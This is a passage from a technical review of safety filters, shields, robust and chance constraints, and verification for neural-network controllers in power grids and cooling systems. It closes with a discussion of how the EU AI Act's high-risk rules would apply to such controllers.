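The proof assumes that the battery follows its equations exactly. If it lost a little charge even at zero power, it would drop below its lower limit. If the network had chosen to discharge, the layer couldn't prevent this, because it adjusts only the amount of power and never switches from discharging to charging. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues note that disturbances call for tighter limits or an invariant set that allows for them. A household can also buy from the grid whatever its battery doesn't supply, but the 20 MWh battery has to cover shortages itself. A layer that checked only whether its charge was between zero and 40 MWh would approve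 selling 10 MWh.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a heat pump to the household battery, with limits on the room temperature as well. Its safety layer keeps the household in states from which the controller can bring both the battery and the room temperature back within their limits in one step. For a pendulum and a drone, where a mistake can take longer to correct, the paper uses invariant sets that allow for disturbances.

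*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect safety filter. It passes every decision that is certain to keep the system in the largest invariant set and replaces any other decision with one that is. With 20 MWh in the battery, it would pass any sale of up to 5 MWh. It would replace a sale of 10 MWh with a smaller one, such as 5 MWh.

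One way to approximate such a filter is to calculate the largest invariant set in advance, and another is to pick the nearest decision that satisfies a barrier condition. A predictive filter instead approves a decision only if it can find a plan for afterwards that stays within the limits and ends in a known invariant set. It stores that plan and can carry it out if the network's next proposal fails the check. For the battery, a suitable plan after selling 5 MWh is to stop trading and hold the remaining 15 MWh. The known invariant set can be much smaller than the largest one, since the plan only has to end there.

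The safety test itself can also be wrong. *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems* (2026) describes a safety layer for batteries that help keep a grid's frequency steady. A neural network classifies each proposed operating point as stable or unstable. If a point is classified as unstable, the layer searches for a nearby stable one by trying a limited number of directions, some of them random. Despite the word "guaranteed" in the title, such a layer will approve an unstable point whenever the network misclassifies it as stable, so a guarantee would need a proof about the network.

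### A shield for a power grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), a small single-author preprint, tests a safety shield for a power grid controller in simulations. According to its appendix, the controller can either do nothing or disconnect one line, which redirects power to the others. The shield simulates the next step and vetoes any action that would load a line above 98% of its limit. The controller then does nothing.

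Each run on a grid with 14 buses could last up to 200 steps. The averages come from 30 runs under normal conditions:

| Controller | Steps completed | Peak line loading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 164.3 | 92% |
| Learned, with shield | 187.6 | 89% |
| Random actions, with shield | 102.1 | 96% |

The shield seems to have helped the learned controller, but it didn't always keep the grid running. If each average covers 30 runs, at least two runs of the shielded controller and at least 15 of the random one must have ended early. Under the study's rules, a run ends early when uncleared overloads make the grid collapse. Malik lists several categories of failure but doesn't report how many of these runs fell into each, so the cause of the early endings is uncertain.

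Two weaknesses in the shield's design could plausibly explain this. First, the shield checks only one step ahead. A random controller can disconnect one line after another, and each action may pass the check while leaving fewer lines to carry the load when demand rises. This is the same mistake as selling the battery's reserve. Second, the shield falls back on doing nothing without checking whether that is safe. A home battery's charge stays the same at zero power, but demand on a grid keeps changing, and lines can become overloaded while the controller does nothing.

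In a harder test, one line failed in each of 20 runs. The controller lasted 158 steps on average with the shield and 50 without it. But peak line loading with the shield averaged 114%, far above the 98% at which the shield vetoes an action. The failed line may have caused these overloads directly, or they may have developed while the controller did nothing. Either way, the shield blocked actions it predicted would cause an overload but did not keep the lines within their limits.

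A two-level version, in which a higher-level policy chooses goals and a lower level carries them out, lasted all 200 steps in this test with only 0.25 vetoes per run. On a larger grid, the learned controller without a shield also lasted all 200 steps, so that test doesn't show a survival benefit. The preprint's numbers deserve little weight, because its main text describes a search for the nearest safe action while in the appendix the controller does nothing instead, and it still contains an instruction to insert the missing figures.

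### Shields that accept some risk

A deterministic shield blocks every decision that could lead to failure, however unlikely that is. If a storm could bring down any power line at any moment, nearly every decision carries some risk, and the shield may leave the controller with almost no options. A probabilistic shield instead accepts a small chance of failure.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that a popular design, the δ-shield, doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. The shield blocks a decision if it would raise the lowest achievable chance of failure by more than a set factor. If that factor is two, six allowed decisions in a row can raise the chance from 1% to 64%.

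They also prove that no shield can both keep the chance of failure within a set limit and leave every safe controller alone. In their example, the system enters state A or state B with equal probability, and the total chance of failure may be at most 50%. In each state, the controller can take a safe action or one that is certain to fail. A controller that takes the failing action in only one state fails half the time, which is acceptable, but one that takes it in both always fails. When the system is in one state, the shield can't observe what the controller would have done in the other. If the shield allows the failing action in both states, a controller can exceed the limit, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with a safe controller.

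A shield can settle this in advance, for example by always allowing the gamble in A and never in B. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it can't allow any more controllers without becoming unsafe. Their method builds up such a shield from records of past runs, and the shield stays safe at every stage. But a shield that allows a lot may need a very large number of records.

Invariant sets can also be probabilistic. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set of states in which some policy can keep the system for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. With $N = 288$ five-minute steps and $\epsilon = 1\%$, the system has at least a 99% chance of staying in the set for a day, but the guarantee for a year is only $0.99^{365}$, or 2.6%.

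Their method estimates the set from recorded transitions, without equations for the system. It assumes that the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of known features of the current state and decision, and it needs a safe set to start from. The proof covers the estimate for a set fixed in advance, with separate data for each stage of the calculation. In practice, the shield would keep enlarging its set with data it has already used. Hashimoto and colleagues say the proof doesn't cover this and it would need a separate certification argument.

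*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) also drops the assumption about features. Its controller has a risk budget, and a trained network estimates how much of it each decision will use. When a proposed decision is too risky, the shield mixes in the one with the lowest estimated risk. This bounds only the expected total cost, and how tight the bound is depends on the accuracy of the network's estimates.

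### Re-planning over scenarios

A system can also use the network's decision as a starting point and replan at every step. *Neural-Progressive Hedging* (Ghosh, Lim and colleagues, 2022) does this with stochastic programming, which optimises a decision over many possible futures. The method first trains a policy by reinforcement learning without constraints. In operation, it samples scenarios for the next few steps and looks for the best plan that meets the limits in every scenario.

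Each of these plans assumes that the battery's operator knows whether a shortage is coming. The best plan is to sell 10 MWh if there will be no shortage and 5 MWh if there will be one. But the operator has to decide before knowing, so the first decision must be the same in both scenarios. The method averages the plans, which initially gives 7.5 MWh, and then penalizes each plan for departing from the average. It solves the scenarios again with these penalties and repeats the process until the plans agree on the first decision. Here they settle at 5 MWh, the most that the battery can sell without failing in either scenario. The controller carries out only the first decision, then samples new scenarios and starts again.

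This method suits resource allocation because the uncertainty usually comes from outside factors, such as demand, and doesn't depend on the controller's decisions. A scenario generator can therefore learn from historical records. Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on investment portfolios and on moving bicycles between bike-sharing stations, where it outperformed the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with. If the costs and constraints are convex, the plans are guaranteed to converge to the best one for the sampled scenarios.

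The limits hold only for those scenarios, and only if the model of the system is accurate. If no sample contains a shortage, the method will sell all 10 MWh. It can also fail just after the last step it considers. For example, a six-hour plan may leave no charge for the seventh hour. Requiring every plan to end in an invariant set would prevent this.

### What overriding costs

Even a necessary override costs the battery's owner the revenue from 5 MWh. An overly cautious layer costs more, because a reserve of 18 MWh instead of 15 lets the owner sell only 2 MWh. The layer can also make a controller behave erratically. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a controller that did not account for its safety layer kept choosing unsafe actions, so the system swung back and forth near the boundary.

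Training with the layer in place can remove this conflict. Oh and colleagues treat the layer as part of the environment, so the controller learns only from the results of safe decisions. They prove that if the layer is a perfect filter, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in this environment is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy. This holds because a perfect filter never blocks anything a safe policy would do. In their simulated robot tasks, no violations occurred even during training, and the final controllers performed at least as well as ones trained without a filter.

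The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that training starts inside the invariant set, and that the system's behaviour doesn't change. It also requires the same filter to stay in place when the controller is in operation. If the filter has always cut a learner's 10 MWh sales to 5, training hasn't discouraged the learner from proposing 10, and it would sell the full 10 if someone removed the filter.

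*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares treating the layer as part of the environment with making it the last step of the policy. In both cases, proposals to sell 6, 8 or 10 MWh all become a sale of 5 and earn the same reward, an effect the paper calls action aliasing. If the layer is part of the environment, a second network that estimates future rewards has to learn this effect from experience. If it is part of the policy, the training signal can vanish, as with the clamp in the previous section.

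The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. A proposal of 10 MWh then scores worse than one of 6 MWh, so the learner moves towards 5 MWh. In the experiments, aliasing did more harm when the layer was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment. With a suitable penalty, however, controllers with the layer in their policy matched or outperformed the others across a range of tasks.

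Adding a safety layer only after training can leave a controller stuck. In the obstacle test by Zhao and colleagues, a network trained with penalties alone headed for a gap between two obstacles. The safety layer activated too late to turn it around, and it stayed trapped there. The controller trained with the barrier condition built in went around the gap.

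## What if conditions differ from those assumed?

Suppose the line in the two-generator example consists of three parallel circuits that can carry 20 MW each, and a storm brings one of them down. The line's limit falls from 60 to 40 MW. The slightly wrong network from the section on verification has only demand as an input, so it still sends up to 60.83 MW. It now overloads the line at every demand above 40 MW, by as much as 20.83 MW. The proof that the flow never exceeds 60.83 MW still holds, but the operator compared that figure with the old limit of 60 MW.

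A designer can make the limit $K$ a second input to the network. The exact rule is then $p_1 = d - \max(0, d - K)$, and a verifier can check the network for every demand from 40 to 120 MW combined with every limit from 40 to 60 MW. A clamp also works if someone lowers its limit from 60 to 40 MW. Both methods work only once the controller has received notice of the outage. If the limit can drop without warning, the plan has to allow for the drop in advance.

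### Robust constraints and chance constraints

A robust constraint must hold in every case in a declared uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$g(p, \xi) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } \xi \in \mathcal{U},$$

where $p$ is the plan, $\xi$ is whatever the operator doesn't know, and $g$ is positive when the plan breaks the limit. If the line's limit could be anything from 40 to 60 MW, a robust plan sends at most 40 MW. At a demand of 100 MW, this costs 3,800 an hour instead of 3,200. A worst-case proof about a network is a guarantee of the same type, with the input domain as the uncertainty set.

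Conventional optimisers can also produce robust plans for AC grids. *Robust AC Optimal Power Flow with Robust Convex Restriction* (2020) does this for grids with up to 179 buses, assuming demand fluctuations of 1% at every load. The plans cost at most about 1% more than ordinary ones, and none broke a limit in 10,000 random cases drawn from the assumed set of fluctuations. The plans also did much better than ordinary ones when cases were drawn from a normal distribution, but some of these cases can fall outside the assumed set, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

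A chance constraint has to hold only with a stated probability:

$$P\big(g(p, \xi) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Researchers have applied this idea to dispatch at least since *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2012). Suppose the cheap generator is a wind farm whose output differs from the plan by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 MW. The expensive generator makes up the difference, and nobody can throttle the turbines before the next dispatch. The operator wants the flow to stay within 60 MW with a probability of 99.9%. A normal error exceeds 3.09 standard deviations only 0.1% of the time, so the plan needs a margin of 3.09 × 2, or about 6.2 MW. Each megawatt of margin costs 30 an hour, so the guarantee costs about 186 an hour.

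This is an individual chance constraint because it concerns one limit. A joint chance constraint requires the plan to meet all limits at once with the stated probability. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy* (2025) applies one to line flows, voltages and generator outputs. In its model, every generator compensates for a fixed share of the forecast error, so an error at one wind farm changes the flows on many lines.

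A simple way to meet a joint constraint is to divide the allowed risk among the limits. With 1,000 limits and a total risk of 0.1%, each limit gets one in a million. The margin on the wind farm's line then grows to 4.75 standard deviations, or 9.5 MW, and costs 285 an hour. This method is usually too cautious because overloads tend to happen together, but the exact joint probability is hard to calculate. *Explicit Ensemble Learning Surrogate for Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Javadi and Kargarian, 2025) instead trains several linear classifiers on simulated cases and uses their boundaries as limits. On a 118-bus grid, the resulting costs were within 0.03% of the reference on average. But the boundaries are approximations learned from samples, so staying within them doesn't prove that the plan meets the joint constraint.

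### Heavier tails

The 6.2 MW margin depends on forecast errors being normally distributed, and real errors may not be. *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds heavy tails and skew in wind forecast errors from Nord Pool, the Nordic power exchange. With heavy tails, very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

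Suppose the wind farm's errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy tails, scaled to the same standard deviation of 2 MW. The 99.9% guarantee then needs a margin of 11.8 MW and costs 354 an hour. If the operator keeps the old margin, the line overloads in about 0.64% of decisions instead of 0.1%. With a controller that acts every five minutes, that is nearly two overloads a day instead of two a week.

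The Nord Pool study fits a mixture of several normal distributions, which can reproduce skew and heavy tails. Individual constraints require only the total error, which determines how much the generators must make up, and two further quantities per line, which determine the flow. The study therefore avoids modelling every wind farm's error jointly with all the others. A joint constraint on many lines would require more statistics.

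An operator who doesn't trust any one distribution can require the guarantee to hold for a whole family of them. Such a constraint is *distributionally robust*. If the family contains every distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the necessary margin is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}},$$

which is 63 MW in the example, more than the line can carry. The family therefore has to be smaller. *Data-based Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimal Power Flow, Part II* (2018) builds its constraints from records of past forecast errors, so the guarantee again depends on how closely the future resembles those records. Physical facts can help more than statistics here. If the wind farm has only 65 MW of turbines, it can never overload the line by more than 5 MW, however bad the forecast.

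### Using a verifier to set a stability margin

A grid also has to survive faults. After a short circuit, generators that normally turn in step can drift apart, and if they drift too far, the grid loses stability. Engineers check this by simulating the fault, which can take tens of seconds per plan. Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, trained a neural network to predict the result in under 0.01 seconds. It estimates the index

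$$100 \times \frac{360^\circ - \delta}{360^\circ + \delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest angle between any two generators' rotors during the simulation. A positive index counts as stable.

An optimiser then looked for the cheapest plan with a predicted index above a threshold. On a 500-bus grid modelled on South Carolina, it found a plan that cost \$19,035.60 and had an index of 61.3. The plan was stable under the forecast conditions. But renewable output could differ from the forecast by up to 20%, loads by up to 10% and other generation by up to 8%, and two of a few hundred random simulations within these ranges were unstable.

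Su and Zhao therefore used the verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether the predicted verdict stayed "stable" throughout the ranges. If it didn't, they raised the threshold and solved the dispatch problem again. A threshold of 61.9 failed and one of 63.3 passed. The final plan moved about 26 MW from one generator to another and cost \$22.20 more, an increase of 0.1%.

The proof covers the network's classifications, not the grid's behaviour. The verified network classifies plans as stable or unstable and was correct in 99.15% of test cases. A second network predicted the stability index for the optimiser, with an average error of 1.86. The procedure raised the index by only 2.0, so the added margin is about as large as the average prediction error. An operator would need bounds on the error between the network and the simulation, and on the error between the simulation and the grid, before treating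 the plan as proved stable.

### Demand outside the training range

Afrin and Ardakanian (2026), in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, measured what happens when a network leaves its training range. They trained three dispatch networks on a 14-bus grid with every load within 10% of its usual value. DeepOPF predicts some of the settings and calculates the rest, PINN includes the physics in its training score, and FSNet repairs its own output with gradient steps. Each test scenario had 1,000 cases. The table shows the percentage of plans that met every limit:

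| Scenario | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the training range | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Extreme weather | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Light load | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.6 |
| Load shifted between regions | 50.9 | 7.5 | 99.5 |
| Heavy load | 79.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

A clean test record within the training range did not predict results in the other scenarios. FSNet did best, but its success on this small grid may not carry over to others, because its repair steps diverged in the 57-bus comparison described in the section on built-in limits.

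The remedy was to check every plan with a power-flow solver. If a plan breaks a limit, a filter works out how the violation depends on each setting, adjusts the settings and checks again, up to 40 times. With this filter, all three networks met every limit in every test case. An average decision took 64 to 70 milliseconds, compared with 220 for a conventional optimiser. The filter may fail to find an allowed plan, but it reports when this happens, so the operator can use another method.

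In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues got similar results on a larger grid, with 118 buses. They trained networks on typical conditions, then roughly doubled the spread of the loads. The typical method's errors and violations grew two- to threefold. In a second test, with heavy load, congested lines and different operating limits, a plain AC network's average error in generator output rose from 0.3% to 87%. Networks trained with physics-based penalties did no better, because the penalties encoded the old limits.

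Only two methods kept violations low in that test, and both used an optimiser to repair the network's plan under the new limits. For AC dispatch, each decision took 564 milliseconds with repair, even in typical conditions, compared with 11 for the plain network. The result is evidence for repair with up-to-date limits, but it provides little evidence about whether the underlying networks had learned anything that would still apply under the new limits.

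Average results can hide failures under changed conditions. *Self-Supervised Learning for Soft-Constrained AC-OPF in Multiphase Distribution Systems* (2026) changed every load and the available output of every small local generator by at least 20%. The median plan's objective value was still within 0.21% of the optimum on one grid and 0.06% on another, but 26% of plans on the first grid and 13% on the second were more than 1% off.

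### Changed grid layouts

A line failure changes the flow on every other line, yet many dispatch networks don't take the grid's layout as an input. Chehade and Zhu tested two that do, using line and generator outages that hadn't occurred in training. On three congested grids, these two networks' worst overload per case averaged between 2.5% and 17.6% of the line's capacity. Chehade and Zhu's own Loop-OPF, the network made of solver steps, averaged at most 1.6%. Its optimality proof still holds for the damaged grid under the same conditions as before, because every step uses the new grid's equations.

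Chen and colleagues account for an outage indirectly, by having a solver recalculate the DC plan for the damaged grid. The network then corrects that plan as usual. On the 9,241-bus grid, with the fast power-flow version, the largest violation averaged 0.64 to 0.68 pu with a line out, about the same as the 0.66 pu without an outage. However, the test left out 11% to 13% of the sampled outages because the DC problem had no solution or the power-flow equations became numerically unreliable, and these may well be the outages that worry operators most.

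Training on well-chosen outages can help. In *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Arowolo and Cremer (2025) trained a network on an intact 118-bus grid, and its plans for single outages differed from the optimal cost by 6.9% on average. Adding the 100 most expensive outage cases to the training data cut this gap to 1.4%. But a plan can be close to the optimal cost and still be unsafe. Even on the intact grid, the network's worst line overload in the tests was 4.9 pu, and Arowolo and Cremer say they can't guarantee that it meets every limit. In *Residual Correction Models for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), further training on outages of the same grid cut the error in meeting the constraints about sevenfold, again without a bound on the worst case.

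Random outages are less useful for training a network that must work on an unfamiliar grid. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained three networks to do the power-flow calculation, which predicts the voltages that result from given generator settings. They trained the networks on grids with 30 to 118 buses and tested them on one with 500. Adding two random outages to each training case helped one network but could make the other two worse, possibly because some of the damaged grids had no valid solution. Varying the electrical properties of the lines worked better and cut one network's power mismatch by up to 54.6%. None of the strategies that used only small grids worked as well as training on the 500-bus grid itself.

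*Beyond Accuracy* (Liu, Stiasny and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to use such a network in place of the power-flow solver that checks each plan. The study tested neural power-flow solvers on 50 layouts of a 14-bus grid. When both layout and load differed from the training data, the three networks that take graph data as input produced no answers that met the study's "practical" standard. That standard is lenient, since it lets the typical power mismatch at a bus reach twice the typical load. Training on a mixture of all 50 layouts raised the share of acceptable answers to only 8–19%.

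### False measurements

A controller can also fail because its measurements are wrong. If the errors have a known limit, a proof can cover them with a wider input domain. Suppose the demand meter in the two-generator example can be off by 3 MW. The verifier then checks all readings from 37 to 123 MW, and the slightly wrong network's worst flow rises from 60.83 to 60.92 MW. Supply can still differ from true demand by up to 3 MW, so the grid also needs a reserve to cover the difference.

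Feeding the line limit to the controller makes safety also depend on that limit being correct. A clamp enforces whatever limit it receives, even if it is wrong, and the power-flow filter can only test a plan against the grid data it has.

Tampering also undermines probabilistic guarantees. The controller from the first section overloads the line by 8 MW when the demand reading is 99 MW, and has a 2.5% chance of any overload if all demands are equally likely. An attacker who can shift the reading by up to 2 MW can cause the 8 MW overload whenever true demand is between 97 and 101 MW. The 2.5% figure then no longer applies, but a proof that covers every reading in the domain still holds.

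Su and Zhao measured how easily small input changes can mislead their stability classifier. They took 1,000 random operating points and let every input vary by up to 5%. A quick search found a change that reversed the classification for 63.4% of the points. The verifier proved that no such change existed for 36.2%, and the other 0.4% remained undecided. A real plan with a stability margin might be harder to attack than these random points. Still, a classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered data could misclassify most of these points if someone chose the input errors deliberately.

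Attackers can tamper with training data instead of live data. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) notes that this threat to dispatch networks has received less study, partly because people assume training data are more secure. Verification helps because a proof about the finished weights holds whatever data produced them. It doesn't help if the attacker also changes the limits the verifier uses.

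Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that Saman Zonouz's laboratory has tricked AI systems with false data in several studies. Zonouz wants the power grid to keep operating safely even if an AI system fails or an attacker takes control of it, because no AI system can be made immune to both.

### Detecting that the controller has left its domain

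A guarantee is useful only if the operator knows when it applies. For a proof over a box of inputs, a monitor can check this exactly by comparing each reading with its lower and upper bound, which takes 198 comparisons for 99 loads. If demand in the two-generator example reaches 125 MW, the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies.

A network without such a proof has no sharp boundary, only a region where it had plenty of training data. *Out-of-distribution detection* tries to recognise inputs unlike those data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the basic form. A detector gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$, such as its distance from the nearest training example, and raises an alarm if

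$$s(x) \ge \lambda.$$

A higher threshold $\lambda$ causes fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. If 1% of ordinary inputs exceed $\lambda$, a controller that acts every five minutes will set off about three false alarms a day, and operators may start to ignore them.

The score also has to account for combinations of readings. Suppose two towns' demands each range from 20 to 60 MW in the training data but always rise and fall together. A reading of 20 MW in one town and 60 MW in the other passes a check of each range, even though the training data contain nothing like it. A proof that holds for every combination within the two ranges still covers this case.

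Even a perfect detector can't recognise a change that doesn't show in its inputs. A demand of 100 MW looks as ordinary after the storm as before it, so a detector that receives only demand raises no alarm while the network overloads the line. Tampered readings can look ordinary too. The detector therefore needs the state of every circuit as well as the demand, preferably from a source that an attacker can't reach through the same system.

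An ordinary input doesn't guarantee a good decision either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the domain in which developers must show that a system is safe from the part of it that the system has learned correctly. Gaps in the training data or faulty learning can leave regions inside the domain where the system makes errors. The band between 98 and 100 MW, where the overload occurs, is one such region. A detector would not be expected to raise an alarm there, since the training data could include many demands in that band.

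An alarm can also come too late. If the proof covers demands up to 120 MW and demand can rise by 5 MW per step, the monitor has to switch to a fallback controller at 115 MW. If the fallback needs the expensive generator, which can add only 10 MW per step, the switch may have to happen even earlier.

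## Where are such controllers used, and what rules apply?

Most of the learned systems that infrastructure operators now describe are used to forecast conditions or advise staff. The best-documented examples of direct control are in cooling, where a mistake usually takes minutes to cause damage. The main rules and guidelines for these systems call for testing, monitoring and human oversight. A few also mention formal proof, but none requires a worst-case guarantee for a neural network.

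### Forecasts, advice and control

A forecasting network predicts demand or wind output, and a conventional optimiser makes the decision. The optimiser enforces the limits, so a bad forecast can't make it choose a plan that overloads the line. But a bad forecast can still cause a shortage. In the two-generator example, an operator who expects steady demand may leave the slow, expensive generator off, and supply then falls short when demand jumps. A rule that keeps some of that generator's output in reserve would prevent this, but a proof about the forecasting network's output range wouldn't.

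Advisory systems leave the decision to a person. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes more accurate forecasts and decision-support tools that give control-room staff recommendations in real time. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., sees enormous potential in AI but doesn't expect to realise it quickly. Its *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five needs that an operator has to meet before AI can work in the long term.

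With either kind of system, the limits still depend on the dispatch software, the staff, and the protective relays that disconnect a line when something goes wrong. Of these, the staff are the least able to check a plan in detail. A power-flow calculation can check a thousand line flows in the time available, while a person can notice that a recommendation looks odd but can't check that many flows by eye.

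AI also controls equipment directly, mostly on a small scale. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight US and foreign partner agencies, gives examples of AI use at each level of an industrial plant. At the lowest level, some programmable logic controllers (the small industrial computers that open valves and switch motors) now run pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing. At higher levels, nearly all the examples are predictions, warnings or recommendations.

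### Cooling

In 2016, neural networks built by DeepMind recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. By 2018, the system was applying the settings itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how much energy various combinations of settings would use, and chose the most efficient one predicted to meet the safety constraints. DeepMind reported at the time that energy savings had grown from 12% to about 30% as the system collected more data.

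DeepMind also described the safeguards. Data-centre staff wrote a list of constraints, and the software checked each chosen setting against it. The local control system then checked the setting against its own list before acting on it. The software discarded settings whose predicted effects were too uncertain. Staff could take back control at any time, and the plant would then run on its ordinary rules.

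These checks give different levels of protection. Software can enforce a limit on a pump's speed exactly, with a simple comparison, because the controller sets the speed directly. The clamp on the cheap generator's output works the same way. The server room's temperature is a result of the controller's decision, so the software can only predict whether it will stay within its limit. In live trials at two other facilities, Luo and colleagues used both kinds of check. Their controller considered only actions that met the fixed rules for the equipment, then discarded those that a trained network predicted would push readings such as temperatures out of range. A wrong prediction could let a bad action through.

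Cooling systems leave time to correct such errors because temperatures change slowly. Suppose the servers produce 1,000 kW of heat, a controller removes only 900 kW, and it takes 60 megajoules to warm the room and its equipment by 1 °C. The extra 100 kW then raises the temperature by 1 °C every ten minutes. If the limit is 3 °C away, staff or a backup controller have half an hour to step in. If the controller stopped the cooling altogether, they would have three minutes. On a power grid, an overloaded line may also take minutes to overheat, but after a short circuit, generators can fall out of step within seconds. A fallback that works in a data centre might therefore be too slow for a grid.

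### When the EU's AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act puts extensive duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. One high-risk category is AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. For AI in products covered by certain EU product laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, no provider of an infrastructure controller has to meet the high-risk requirements.

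Some providers may never have to comply with the rules, which will cover a system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that. One unit sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The recital that explains the exemption refers to changes to the "design" and doesn't mention retraining, which can change every weight in a network without changing its layers.

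The Omnibus also rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it has a safety function, meaning that the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that this second test can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. However, under a recital in the Omnibus, a system intended solely for performance optimisation, automation or convenience has no safety function.

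How this applies in practice depends partly on guidelines that the Commission published for comment in May 2026. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises the draft's conditions for classing an infrastructure system as high-risk. The provider must intend the system as a safety component, the system must be used in one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one electricity company and not at another.

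The European Commission gives examples, and McCann FitzGerald sorts several of them by outcome:

| System | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to live traffic | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow but changes nothing itself | No | Only provides insight |
| Measures pressure in the water supply | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
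| Detects anomalies to monitor load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | Supports decisions about critical functions |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warns a grid control centre of likely outages | No | Only one precaution among several |
| Forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes | No | No direct link between the system and harm |

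The last row is surprising, because the Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could lead to poor dispatch and affect grid stability. The shortage in the two-generator example could happen this way. The Commission treats such a forecast as low-risk because other decisions come between it and any harm.

The two kinds of grid monitoring are also hard to tell apart. Anomaly detection that supports decisions on critical functions is high-risk, but the draft also describes a system that "lacks a direct safety function", where a human operator checks the anomalies it finds. Since the provider states the intended purpose, the wording of the product description could decide which rules apply.

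### Would a dispatch network be high-risk?

None of the electricity examples is a network that sets the output of generators, so its status must be inferred from the general rules. Suppose a network chooses $p_1$ in the two-generator grid, and a separate conventional device stops the flow from exceeding 60 MW. The network is meant to reduce cost, which isn't a safety function, and the device still protects the line if the network fails. This network would probably not be high-risk, by the reasoning in the demand-forecasting example.

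Without the separate device, an error in the network could overload the line, so the consequence test might apply. The traffic-light example supports this reading, since that system also shares out a limited resource and acts without waiting for a person. But the draft excludes systems that only optimise cost or performance and don't directly protect anything. A recital in the original Act also describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. The Commission relies on the same idea when it compares a detector of heavy loads on bridges to an emergency button. A grid can't run without dispatch, so a provider could argue that a dispatch network is not a safety component, and the draft doesn't settle whether it is.

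An independent limiter therefore makes the grid safer and may also take the network out of the high-risk category. The change in category is reasonable if the limiter works, but the AI Act won't ensure that it does, because a fixed rule such as $\min(u, 60)$ is ordinary software, not AI as the Act defines it. Other laws and standards govern the limiter's reliability.

### What high-risk status would require

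The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, document it, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The system must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack. The European Union lists the dangers these duties are meant to address, including unpredictable model behaviour and poor robustness. For testing, the Act requires "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. It does not set the thresholds, and Levy and Perl want regulators to do so.

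The Act requires neither a proof nor a bound on the worst violation. A provider could submit a worst-case proof as evidence of robustness, or test results alone. The controller from the first section, which overloads the line by up to 8 MW in a narrow band of demands, would pass a test that allowed a 3% chance of violation.

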